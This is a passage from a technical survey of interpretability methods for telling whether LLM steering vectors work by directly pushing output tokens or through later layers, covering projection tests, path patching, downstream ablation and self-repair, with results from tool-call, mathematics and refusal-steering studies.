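| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 52 | 126 | 0 |

The last layer provides a check on the method. A vector added there can affect the next token only directly, so removing the directions that point at the tool names should eliminate almost all of its effect, and it does. At the middle layers, 92 to 100% of the switches still happen after the removal, which is good evidence that steering there does not depend on a direct push on the tool names.

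But the share of switches that survive depends heavily on the layer. The researchers chose each middle layer because their vector outperformed a direct push on the names by the widest margin there. In Gemma, with the renamed tools and only the direction between the two names removed, 101 of 108 switches survived at layer 20 of 34, 101 of 170 at layer 23, 46 of 184 at layer 26, and 3 of 192 at layer 30. A value of ρ therefore applies to a vector at one layer, and a high value in the middle of a model is little evidence about a vector for the same behaviour added at a later layer.

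### What can survive besides a concept

A high ρ does not rule out direct pushes on tokens outside T because, as Gupta points out, the projection controls only the tokens in T. If T contains "honest" and "true", the remainder can still directly push "candid", "sincere" or "frankly". The same word also has several tokens, with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and each has its own row.

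Even if a word in T keeps the same logit, it can become more probable if the remainder lowers the logits of its competitors. This seems to have happened in a smaller test by Wu, Wang and colleagues with 30 pairs. When they removed only the target tool's direction at the last layer, 30% of pairs still switched in Gemma and 20% in Llama. When they removed all fifteen directions, no pair switched. Any effect at the last layer must be direct, so the remainder in the first case probably still lowered the logit of the original tool's name. T should therefore include words that the vector lowers as well as those it raises.

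Later layers can also turn the remainder back into the words the researcher removed. This happens in all the switches that survive at the middle layers, because the model writes a name that the remainder does not directly push. It may also have happened in Xu's experiment, where Gemma-2-2B-IT, steered with the cleaned vector, began its answer about sound waves with "Imagine you're on a train". Its unsteered answer began with a definition. Ward and colleagues saw the same thing with their backtracking vector, without any projection. An effect's survival is therefore evidence that some of it is indirect, but not that it is conceptual.

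Vectors that are perpendicular at the layer of the edit can still have similar effects on the output. The 2024 post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes vectors for layer 8 of the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. The author started from one vector that made the model answer in code and optimised others to produce similar activations at layer 16, while keeping each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Hundreds of them also made the model write code. They needed to be much longer than the original, and those the author scaled down to its length did not produce code, so they may work by putting the model into states it never reaches by itself. Sinii and colleagues found less redundancy in their reasoning vectors, where accuracy fell with each additional perpendicular vector.

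*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) comes closer to the projection test, but it removes the direction of a behaviour instead of the directions of words. Some steering vectors also induced a second, unintended behaviour. Steering could still induce that behaviour after the researchers removed its direction from the vector at every layer.

### When the projection removes an indirect effect

A low ρ is ambiguous too. In the two-coordinate example, v = (2, 0) raises "sea" directly by 2, and a later layer responds by raising "harbour" by 1.5. The unembedding row for "sea" is (1, 0), so removing "sea" from v leaves (0, 0). This deletes the coordinate that the later layer reads, so both effects disappear and ρ is zero, even if the score counts only "harbour", whose rise was entirely indirect.

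This is a practical problem wherever the direction that later layers use for a concept resembles the rows for that concept's words, as it may for caution in Gemma 3 12B. In Gupta's own algebra, the difference between steering with v and with v⊥ contains the direct effect on T plus the indirect effect of the removed part. Gupta nevertheless concludes that ρ measures the fraction of the steering effect carried by each path, which would hold only if the removed part had no indirect effect and the two parts' effects on the score were additive.

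The effects of the two parts often don't add up to the full vector's effect when the score depends on crossing a threshold. In another test by Wu, Wang and colleagues, at the last layer of Gemma 3 4B, the full vector switched 97% of 30 pairs. The part along the target tool's direction switched none by itself, and the remainder switched 17%. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token changes its tool call only when the new tool's logit overtakes the old one's, and neither part alone was usually enough. If we counted only switches, we would conclude that the direct push on the target's name contributes nothing, even though every effect at this layer is direct. Gupta's second version of ρ would be a better choice here because it avoids much of this problem by using the change in average log-probability between honest and deceptive words.

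### Controls for the projection test

The removed part, A⁺Av, is also worth testing on its own. If it reproduces the steering effect at its natural length and v⊥ does not, the effect depends on that part, though it may still work through later layers. Scaling A⁺Av up to the length of v instead tests whether a stronger push is sufficient. In the Gemma test above, the scaled-up part switched every pair, but it was several times stronger than the same part of the original vector. This showed that a strong enough push on the name is sufficient, which is unsurprising at the last layer.

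A second control removes the directions of the same number of random tokens. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, 50 unrelated directions contain on average about 1.2% of a vector's squared length, so removing them should barely change most vectors. Random tokens will usually remove less than words chosen for their match with v, so a fair comparison should also include random directions that remove an equal length. If removing these lowers the score as much as removing the chosen words does, the loss has little to do with the words.

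A steering vector's effect should mostly survive a small random change anyway. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. The mean difference in the output's classifier scores was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, both below their 0.2 cutoff for a negligible difference. The added vectors had a length of only 1, which may be short next to an unscaled difference of mean activations, so the result doesn't show that large changes would also have little effect.

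Venkatesh and Kurapath explain it by directions along which an edit doesn't change the logits after passing through the later layers. Such directions can exist even though W_U has full column rank, because later layers can cancel a direct effect. They differ from v⊥, which has no direct effect on T but may have a large total effect, including on T. In a projection test, a ρ near 1 is more informative when the same removal is known to abolish steering at the last layer, as it did for the tool names.

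The third control varies T. Gupta suggests compiling it by hand, from word frequencies in honest and deceptive text, or from a classifier, and reporting the standard deviation of ρ across the versions. It also helps to start with a short list and add inflections, synonyms and translations. At layer 27 of Gemma, removing the target's name left all of the switches in the 30-pair test, but removing all fifteen names left 73%. At layer 21, both removals left every switch in place. Because a larger T takes more out of any vector, the curve of ρ against the size of T should be compared with one for random tokens. If ρ falls much faster for related words than for random ones, the vector relies on directions close to those words. No choice of T can settle whether it relies on them for the direct push or as input to later layers, since the projection changes the vector before it has either effect.

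## Sending the vector down one route at a time with path patching

Unlike the projection test, path patching leaves the steering vector whole and controls which route it can take to the output. The researcher lets the vector through only along the residual stream, only through later MLPs, or only through attention, and measures the effect of each route.

### Activation patching

Path patching developed from activation patching, which uses two prompts and three runs. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the first prompt and runs the second as a baseline. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, with its saved value from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer moves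 towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Steering similarly replaces an activation h with h + v, where v is the steering vector, but h + v may not match any state the model reaches by itself.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the patch matters. Copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary. If the behaviour needs both activations A and B, restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, but breaking A alone removes it. If either is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, and breaking A alone has no effect.

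A patched activation normally affects every later component, so patching it measures the total effect. To split that effect by route, the researcher has to control which components receive the change.

### From components to routes

Splitting an effect by route comes from causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied to language models. The paper gives the example of a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin that affects the disease too. The drug's direct effect is the effect it would have if patients took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug. Its indirect effect is the effect the extra aspirin would have without the drug. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a researcher can rerun a model on the same text under any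 combination of conditions.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to study how the small model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They wanted to know which attention heads affect the output themselves and which work by influencing other heads. Adapted to steering, the procedure is:

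1. Run the model on a text without the steering vector and store the output of every attention and MLP block.
2. Run it on the same text with the vector and store the outputs again.
3. Choose a sender, such as the MLP in layer 15, and a receiver, such as the final residual stream or the input to a later MLP.
4. Run the model without the vector, but give the sender its output from the steered run and hold all other blocks before the receiver at their unsteered outputs. Record what reaches the receiver.
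5. Run the model without the vector once more, give the receiver the recorded input, recompute everything after it, and compare the logits with those from step 1.

In the original method, Wang, Variengien and colleagues freeze the other attention heads but recompute the MLPs, so their "direct" effect includes whatever the MLPs do with the signal. For a steering vector, this would mix the push along the residual stream with the effects of later computation, so the MLPs have to stay frozen as well.

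Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Take two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the stream. The output is x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x)), in which x appears four times, once for each route. The method gives every appearance its own copy:

x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃)).

For steering, each copy is either h or h + v. Setting only x₀ to h + v gives the direct effect. The copy x₁ controls the route through the first layer alone, x₂ the route through the second alone, and x₃ the route through both. These four routes correspond to the terms v, Jv, Kv and KJv in the first-order formula. Path patching also works for large vectors because it runs the actual layers instead of using their slopes.

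The number of routes doubles with every block. A vector added halfway up a 32-layer model has 32 attention and MLP blocks above it, so there are more than four billion routes at a single position, and researchers test them in groups.

### Three routes for a steering vector

The simplest group contains only the direct route. The researcher adds v to the residual stream after the last block, computes the final normalisation exactly, and measures the change in the logits.

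To test the MLPs, the researcher adds v to the input of each later MLP but keeps it out of the attention blocks and the final stream, so only the MLPs' responses travel onwards. If the researcher lets one MLP's response reach the next, the test covers every route made only of MLPs. Otherwise, it covers only routes through a single MLP.

The route through an attention head can be divided further, because queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. The researcher can keep the attention pattern from the unsteered run and compute only the values from the stream that contains v. Sending v only to the queries and keys tests whether it redirects attention.

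If the direct route reproduces the vector's whole effect within a forward pass, the vector is a token push at that layer. Otherwise, the researcher still has to compare the change across texts, because an indirect effect can also be a token push.

### Vectors trained to improve mathematics

Sinii and colleagues applied such tests to their reasoning vectors in a paper last revised in February 2026. In each training run, they added one vector to the output of one layer and kept the model's own weights fixed. They started the vector at zero and trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a program that rewarded correct final answers.

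The table shows average percentage accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. "Sampled" means the model picks tokens according to their probabilities, as it did in training, and "greedy" means it always picks the most likely token.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampled | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampled | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
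| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector one layer earlier | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Full training of the model | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, Qwen's last-layer vector closes 51% of the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model, while Llama's closes 20%. With greedy decoding, Qwen's vector closes about two thirds of the gap and Llama's closes almost none.

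### One word at the start of the answer

A vector at the last layer can reach the output only by the direct route. In Qwen, its main effect is to promote "To" as the first word of the answer. Sinii and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.37 between this vector and the unembedding row for "To". In Llama, the closest matches were weaker, at 0.12 for "final" and 0.11 for "Step".

In Qwen's answers to 1,000 problems, the vector was active throughout, but it raised the probability of "To" mostly at the first position. A constant bonus should have this effect, because "To" is a natural way to open a solution but is rarely a likely next word in the middle of a calculation.

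Adding "To" to the prompt instead of using the vector recovered about three quarters of the gain under both kinds of decoding. Like a patch on the text, this test sets the first word to the one the vector promotes and removes the vector's other effects. The reverse test would keep the vector but force the first word that the unsteered model would have chosen, which would show how much of the gain depends on "To". Trying other openings would also help, since part of the gain may come from any word that commits the model to a worked solution.

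The result held when the researchers trained new vectors on a second dataset. The last-layer vectors again promoted "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama, mostly at the first position.

A vector that only pushes tokens doubled Qwen's sampled score on a mathematics benchmark. Even without a vector, always taking the most likely token instead of sampling raised the score from 14.3 to 24.8, so many of Qwen's sampled errors come from the tokens it happens to pick. A higher score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a vector changes the reasoning within a forward pass.

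In Llama, adding "Step" to the prompt also improved accuracy, and under greedy decoding it worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector's effect isn't limited to the first position, so it also disturbs the steps that follow.

### The vector one layer earlier

The vector just below the last layer passes through one attention block and one MLP, which leaves four routes. Sinii and colleagues separated them by changing the point at which the trained vector enters:

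| Test | Where the vector enters | Open routes |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-layer | After the MLP | Direct |
| Skip-attention | Between attention and the MLP | Direct; through the MLP |
| Unmodified | Before attention | Direct; through the MLP; through attention; through attention and then the MLP |

In Qwen, the skip-layer test gave about the same accuracy as the last-layer vector, and the skip-attention test kept more than half of the full gain. The researchers conclude that the MLP is the main contributor, but their own comparison suggests it has a smaller role. The full vector gains 22.6 points over the untrained model, and the last-layer vector gains 15.1. If the direct route alone does about as well as the last-layer vector, it provides about two thirds of the gain, leaving about a third for the MLP and attention together.

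To test what attention adds, the researchers gave the vector to only the queries, keys or values of one head at a time. The vector apparently still entered the residual stream after attention, because accuracy stayed at the skip-attention level when the chosen projection was unimportant. Giving the vector to any head's queries or keys didn't make much difference, so the vector doesn't work by redirecting attention. Giving it to the values of one particular head closed the remaining accuracy gap.

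This head's attention pattern is unchanged, so it only passes a fixed, transformed copy of the steering vector to the MLP and the output. Steering can also work without the head. When the researchers trained a new vector to be added after attention, it reached 38.8, slightly above the original vector's 36.9.

That leaves the MLP as the main place where context could alter the vector's effect, and another measurement indicates how much context matters. For each token in a set of texts, Sinii and colleagues computed the change the vector caused in the final residual stream and compared it with the average change. The mean cosine similarity for this vector was 0.92, so roughly 85% of the change, in squared length, points the same way in every context. The vector is therefore close to a fixed token push, even though part of its effect is indirect.

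However, this push differs from the last-layer vector's. The average changes the two vectors cause in the final stream have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. Both promote "To", but the earlier vector also promotes the calculation words and code marks described above.

The effects of vectors from earlier layers can depend more on context. For those trained at layers 10, 14 and 16 of Qwen, the similarity in the final stream was about 0.7, so around half of the change is common to all tokens. For Llama's first nine layers, it was 0.53 to 0.64. In Qwen, the similarity is lower in the layers just before the output and rises at the last one, which suggests that the last layer makes varied changes more uniform. Conceptual steering would have to appear in the part that varies, but a varying change could also be a side effect unrelated to the problem.

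Changing where a vector enters the model can also show why it fails. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen reached only about 21%, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 35.5% and 38.2%. The researchers trained vectors at several points between layers 24 and 25, and performance recovered once the vector entered after the normalisation at the start of layer 25. So a vector can steer poorly because something blocks its route, even if later layers could use what it adds.

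### Weaker results in Llama

The same tests gave less clear results in Llama. The full vector raised accuracy by 8.4 points. The direct route alone gave about the same accuracy as the last-layer vector, which gained 3.0 points, so later computation matters relatively more in Llama than in Qwen. About 70% of the full vector's gain remained in the skip-attention test, and no single query, key or value projection accounted for the rest.

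Sinii and colleagues then steered whole heads, first one at a time and then all except one. No single head closed the gap, so they suggest that several heads contribute together. The attention route seems to matter for the original vector, but a different vector, trained to enter after attention, reached an accuracy of 19.9, practically the same as the original's 20.1. Findings about the route one vector takes therefore may not apply to other vectors that produce the same behaviour.

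The researchers also added vectors trained at all layers of the base Llama to the instruction-tuned version. Accuracy rose from 3.3 to 17.0 with the base model's prompt template, but went from 11.8 to 11.7 with the template from the main experiments. If the vectors had improved the model's general mathematical ability, more of the gain should have remained with the second template. Much of it may instead come from getting the model to answer in a suitable format.

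The detailed tests also cover only the last two layers of each model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* points out that steering usually works best in the middle layers, and traces the routes that refusal-steering vectors take from there.

### Routes that do not add up

When we measure each route by itself, the routes' shares of the total effect need not sum to 100%. A variant of the two-coordinate example shows why. The MLP still adds 1.5 × max(0, first coordinate − 1) to the logit of "harbour". Suppose the steering vector is (0.8, 0) and an attention head before the MLP copies half of it into the stream.

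| Open routes | Change in "sea" | Change in "harbour" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | +0.8 | 0 |
| Vector to the MLP input only | 0 | 0 |
| Vector to attention only, whose output continues to the MLP and the logits | +0.4 | 0 |
| All | +1.2 | +0.3 |

With all routes open, the MLP's input is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which is above its threshold, but neither contribution is enough by itself. Opening one route at a time would therefore show no effect on "harbour". Closing either the attention route or the MLP route in the fully steered run would remove the whole 0.3, so each route would appear responsible for all of it.

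Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found the same problem in a small trained model. They studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, and restricted the routes that could feed these heads' values, queries and keys. Restricting the values alone removed 36% of the heads' effect, restricting the queries alone removed 51%, and restricting the keys alone removed 47%. These sum to 134%, but all three restrictions together removed 72%.

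Redundant routes cause the opposite error, because they can make the main heads look unimportant when those heads are removed. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues removed the three heads that normally copy the name "Mary" to the output, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that, in such a nonlinear system, the direct and indirect effects on gender bias nearly summed to the total. A researcher can't assume this for a new vector, so they should test each route both as the only one open and as the only one closed, and report both results. The skip tests of Sinii and colleagues open routes in a fixed order, so they measure what the MLP adds once the direct route is open. The MLP could appear to contribute more or less if it received the vector with the direct route closed.

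### Which run supplies the other values

Every path-patching result depends on the run that supplies the frozen values. For a steering vector, the natural baseline is a run on the same text without the vector, because the two runs then differ only in the vector. Setting blocks to zero or feeding them noise removes their ordinary processing along with their response to the vector.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement can matter. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 50-" and looked for heads that use the number. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. When they corrupted the number with noise on the routes through one head, the share fell to 82.5%, so the head seemed to matter. When they used a different number instead of noise, the share was 88.0%. The head probably helps the model recognise that the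 token is a number, without affecting which number comes next. When they did the same for all heads, the share was 26.9% with noise and 88.1% with a different number.

The same reasoning suggests a second baseline for steering. Comparing a run steered with an honesty vector to an unsteered run reveals every route on which the vector has an effect, including effects that almost any vector of that length would have. Comparing it instead to a run with a random vector, or one for an unrelated trait, would cancel much of this shared effect. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between sentences about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden finds components that distinguish the two, but not those that handle political leaders in general.

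Even with a good baseline, path patching creates combinations that may never occur naturally. In the skip-layer test, the final stream contains the steering vector, but the MLP computes its output as if the vector were absent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expect patches from similar inputs to keep a model closer to its normal states than noise does, but add that it is impossible to tell which method is more accurate without a known mechanism to compare against. Steering may already take the model outside its usual range, and patching adds a mismatch between the model's parts.

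### Effects beyond the next token

Path patching usually measures the logits for one token. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the difference between the logits of two answers but warn that it can mislead when the unsteered model strongly prefers one of them. A patch that merely damages the model will then reduce that answer's lead, which looks like a shift towards the other answer. Checking each logit separately helps to catch this.

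Measuring a vector's effect at only one position can also favour vectors that push output tokens directly. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) chooses the layer for a vector by estimating how much the vector changes the next-token distribution just before a sentence that shows the behaviour. A vector that strongly pushes "Wait" would score well on this measure, while one that makes the model reconsider its approach three sentences later could score close to zero.

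A large change in one token's probability can also be uninformative. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) measures how far a patch lowers the probability of the original answer. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 shows that the model is now unlikely to give that answer, but not what it will write instead. The paper therefore also examines the text that the model generates from the altered state.

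The problem of the first word returns when the models generate text. *What Drives Representation Steering?* avoids it by giving the steered and unsteered models the same answer as input and patching at every position where their most likely next tokens differ. This covers the whole answer but excludes any effect the vector has by changing the text. To measure that effect, a researcher can give the unsteered model the first few words of a steered answer, let it continue without steering, and see how much of the behaviour remains.

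## Freezing or ablating the later components that read the vector

Path patching lets a steering vector act through chosen routes, while downstream ablation starts from an ordinary steered run and stops later components from responding to the vector. If steering still works when none of them can respond, the vector's direct effect on the output is enough to produce it. If steering fails, and the ablation did no other damage, later components produced at least part of the effect. In practice, researchers usually disable one kind of component at a time, such as all the MLPs, which leaves the others able to respond.

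### Four ways to block a response

If two layers above the edit have slopes J and K, they turn a small vector v into v + Jv + Kv + KJv. The table shows what remains of the edit after each intervention.

| Intervention | What remains |
|---|---|
| None | v + Jv + Kv + KJv |
| Freeze the second layer at its unsteered output | v + Jv |
| Hide v from the second layer's input | v + Jv + KJv |
| Set the second layer's output to zero | v + Jv, minus the layer's ordinary output |
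| Subtract v from the stream between the two layers | Jv + KJv |

Freezing the second layer blocks its whole response, including its response to the changes v caused in the first layer's output. Hiding v from the second layer blocks only its response to v itself. Subtracting v from the stream also removes v's direct effect on the model's output, which the other interventions leave intact.

Zeroing is the crudest of the four because it also removes what the layer contributes without steering. In the two-coordinate example, if the stream starts at (3, 0), the later layer adds 3 to "harbour" without steering and 6 with v = (2, 0), so steering accounts for 3. Freezing the layer brings "harbour" back to 3, but zeroing it brings "harbour" to 0. That drop of 6 would make the layer seem to carry twice the effect that steering had.

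### Refusal steering in three models

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha used freezing and hiding to study vectors that make Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B refuse requests. Adding the vector at one middle layer raises the models' refusal rate on harmless requests from at most 1% to between 97 and 100%.

The researchers first looked for important connections from one component's output to a later component's input. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same answer and counted a connection as important if setting it to its steered value made the steered run's next token more likely relative to the unsteered run's. Qwen has 195,865 such connections above the steered layer, too many to patch individually, so they estimated each one's importance from slopes. They averaged the slopes over ten steering strengths up to the full one, which should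 catch some of the thresholds that a slope at the starting point misses.

They then let only the most important connections respond to the vector and froze the rest at their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections (900 of 8,790 in Gemma) recovered 85% of the vector's effect on the logits. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%, as did the remaining connections.

The effect is less concentrated than the 10% figure suggests, because 69% of all connections in Gemma lead to attention queries and keys, which matter little. Based on the published shares, the 900 connections include about 30% of those that lead elsewhere.

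Cheng and colleagues also trained two further refusal vectors each for Gemma and Llama. Each model's three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of important connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and each set worked nearly as well for the other vectors. So vectors that look different at the steered layer can act through mostly the same later components.

The next experiments measured refusals in generated text. To freeze attention, the researchers ran the unsteered model on the text so far, stored the relevant activations and inserted them into the steered run to generate the next token. They repeated this for every token. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmless requests that each model refused.

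| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, nothing blocked | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Attention patterns frozen | 97 | 86 | 93 |
| Attention values frozen | 43 | 1 | 51 |
| Vector hidden from attention values | 65 | 11 | 81 |
| Vector hidden from MLPs | 71 | 47 | 38 |

The paper's main averages also include tests of steering in the opposite direction. On average, freezing the attention patterns caused a drop of 8.83 percentage points, and freezing the values caused a drop of 64. Hiding the vector from the values caused a drop of 47, and hiding it from the MLPs caused a drop of 45.

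The vector's effect therefore depends on changing what the heads copy and depends little on changing where they attend. This may apply only to vectors added to the residual stream. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that vectors added to the queries redirect attention, and that this redirection underlies the accompanying loss of general ability.

The averages for freezing the attention values and for hiding the vector from the MLPs are not directly comparable, because freezing the values blocks everything that reaches them from earlier steered components, while hiding the vector from the MLPs blocks only their response to the vector itself. The two hiding tests are comparable, and their averages are nearly equal, at 47 and 45 points, but the results differ greatly between models. For harmless requests, hiding the vector from the values causes most of the loss of steering in Llama, while hiding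 it from the MLPs causes most of the loss in Qwen.

Even with these components frozen, the vector can affect later tokens through the text the model has already written. A model that has written "I cannot" will probably go on refusing even if the vector has no further effect. The percentages may therefore mostly reflect whether the vector can still change the first few words.

### How much goes straight to the output

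Each model has exactly one connection that runs directly from the steered layer to the output. Cheng and colleagues do not give its importance separately, so the share of the effect that travels straight to the output is unknown. They do report where the highest-ranked connections begin and end:

| | Top connections counted | Leave the steered layer | End at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 24% | 34% |
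| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,000 | 10% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1,500 | 8% | 14% |

In Gemma, at least 33 of the 34 top connections into the output must come from later heads and MLPs. The full set of 900 contains about 92 of the 100 possible connections into the output, so nearly every later component passes on some of the steering. These counts don't measure the strength of each connection, so a single direct connection could still outweigh many others.

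Freezing the attention values still lets the vector affect the output tokens directly and through the MLPs. Llama then refuses only 1% of harmless requests, so the direct effect is far from sufficient in that model. Gemma and Qwen still refuse about half, but the table doesn't separate the direct effect from the MLPs' contribution.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured the direct effect of function vectors on the output. As a benchmark, they used the gain from replacing the activations at all later layers with those from a prompt containing correct examples. The vectors achieved 54% of this gain in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B when added early in the model. They achieved −3% and 6% when added only after the last layer, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The researchers do not rely on this experiment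 because a control vector missed their preset tolerance for matching lengths by about one part in ten thousand. That mismatch does not affect the runs with the function vector itself, so the result still seems good evidence that its direct effect is close to zero.

### Readable words after an attention head

Cheng and colleagues also examined what each head adds to the stream when it reads v at every position. With normalisation included, this is

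c · W_OV diag(γ) v,

where γ is the normalisation's learned gain and c is a positive number. Only c depends on the text, so a researcher can apply the logit lens to this output and get one word list per head.

Some of these lists are readable when the list for the vector itself is not. For one of the trained Gemma vectors, the top tokens include "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". After a head in layer 16, they include "prohibition", "forbidding" and "prevention", and after a head in layer 23 they include "wouldn", "don" and "isn". For Llama's difference-of-means vector, the top tokens include "istan" and "nowhere", but after a head in layer 15 they include "forbidden", "prohibited" and "cannot". This is possible because a head reads from some directions in the stream and writes to others, so it can read a part of the vector that resembles no particular word and write to a direction that resembles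 one.

The examples in the paper's figures are hand-picked from the top 20 tokens of important heads, and the complete lists also include seemingly unrelated tokens. The list for one Llama head starts with "reading" and "Wein" before it reaches "alarming" and "warning". When the researchers add up the contributions of all heads for the trained Gemma vector, the top tokens are "#" and "FormTagHelper". For a few heads, words about harm appear only after the researchers reverse the sign, which they interpret as the head removing the concept. Sending random vectors of the same length through the same heads would help, because a head that specialises in writing about prohibition might produce such words from many different inputs.

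These contributions matter for steering, since hiding the vector from the values causes 73% of the average loss from freezing them. But a head that writes "cannot" into the residual stream regardless of the request may only be pushing indirectly towards the opening tokens of a refusal. "Prohibition" is a less likely first word, so later layers probably turn that signal into something else, perhaps the same few opening phrases every time. The refusal test cannot distinguish a fixed push towards such phrases from a change in the model's judgement of the request, because every answer it counts as successful contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

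### Adding the vector, then subtracting it

Shih and colleagues removed the vector partway through the model instead of blocking components. They added function vectors for four word tasks, such as translating English into Spanish, at an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then subtracted the same vector at a later layer, keeping the changes that the layers in between had made in response. If those layers had turned the vector into their own representation of the task, the model should keep performing it.

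Fourteen vectors, seven per model, had a clear steering effect. For all fourteen, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the model. Much of the effect first survived subtraction at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. This is evidence against the idea that an early edit quickly becomes a lasting internal state that no longer depends on the vector.

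Subtracting v between two layers removes both the direct effect v and the second layer's response Kv, so a loss of steering does not show that the vector works by a direct push. Steering would be lost if the vector only pushed output tokens, but also if many later layers had to read it from the residual stream. Subtracting v at late layers also removes the direct effect entirely, yet much of the steering survives. Adding the vector after the last layer has almost no effect. Together, these two results suggest that later components keep reading the vector through much of the model's depth.

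A task effect that survives subtraction of the vector at a late layer is weaker evidence for a task representation. Comparison vectors matched to the function vectors began to affect the answers at layers 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama, so by the time the task effect survived subtraction, edits unrelated to the task were also changing the answers. The function vectors in the main comparison were also 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change they were meant to imitate. Vectors that large may disrupt the layers they pass through, and subtracting them later does not undo that disruption.

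*Stories in Space* (2026) describes an edit that seems to disappear without any subtraction. Steering towards happiness at a single layer changed what linear classifiers read at that layer, but the change faded within a few layers and the output stayed the same. Steering at a range of layers did change the output. The paper suggests that the model repairs itself. It is also possible that the vector remains in the stream but doesn't match the directions that the later classifiers read. Sinii and colleagues found something similar with their reasoning vectors. The change that an early vector causes at a later layer is almost perpendicular to the vector trained at that layer.

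### How later layers compensate

Later layers often make up for a component that researchers disable. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts. In some cases a later attention layer then promoted the answer more strongly. Late MLPs, which normally push the top answer down, also did so less. For ablations at middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

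Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in models of many sizes, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Disabling a head sometimes raised the logit above its original value.

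The final normalisation alone accounted for perhaps 30% of the repair when every later component was frozen. Disabling a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains of each logit is scaled up. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the division scales up the remaining 9.5 by 2%. The logit ends at 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Setting a head to zero can change the length so much that the correct logit rises even though the head was contributing to it. An experiment that freezes all later heads and MLPs therefore needs to state whether it froze the normalisation too.

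The word "repair" suggests a reaction to damage, and Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is none. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they changed it in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to a complete reversal (λ = −1). The contribution of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line:

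contribution = own + γλ.

A component with negative γ opposes the signal in the intact model, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. In Gemma-2-9B, one such neuron normally lowered the verdict's margin by 2.1, but its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On this account, a researcher who deletes the signal mistakes the end of an existing opposition for a rescue.

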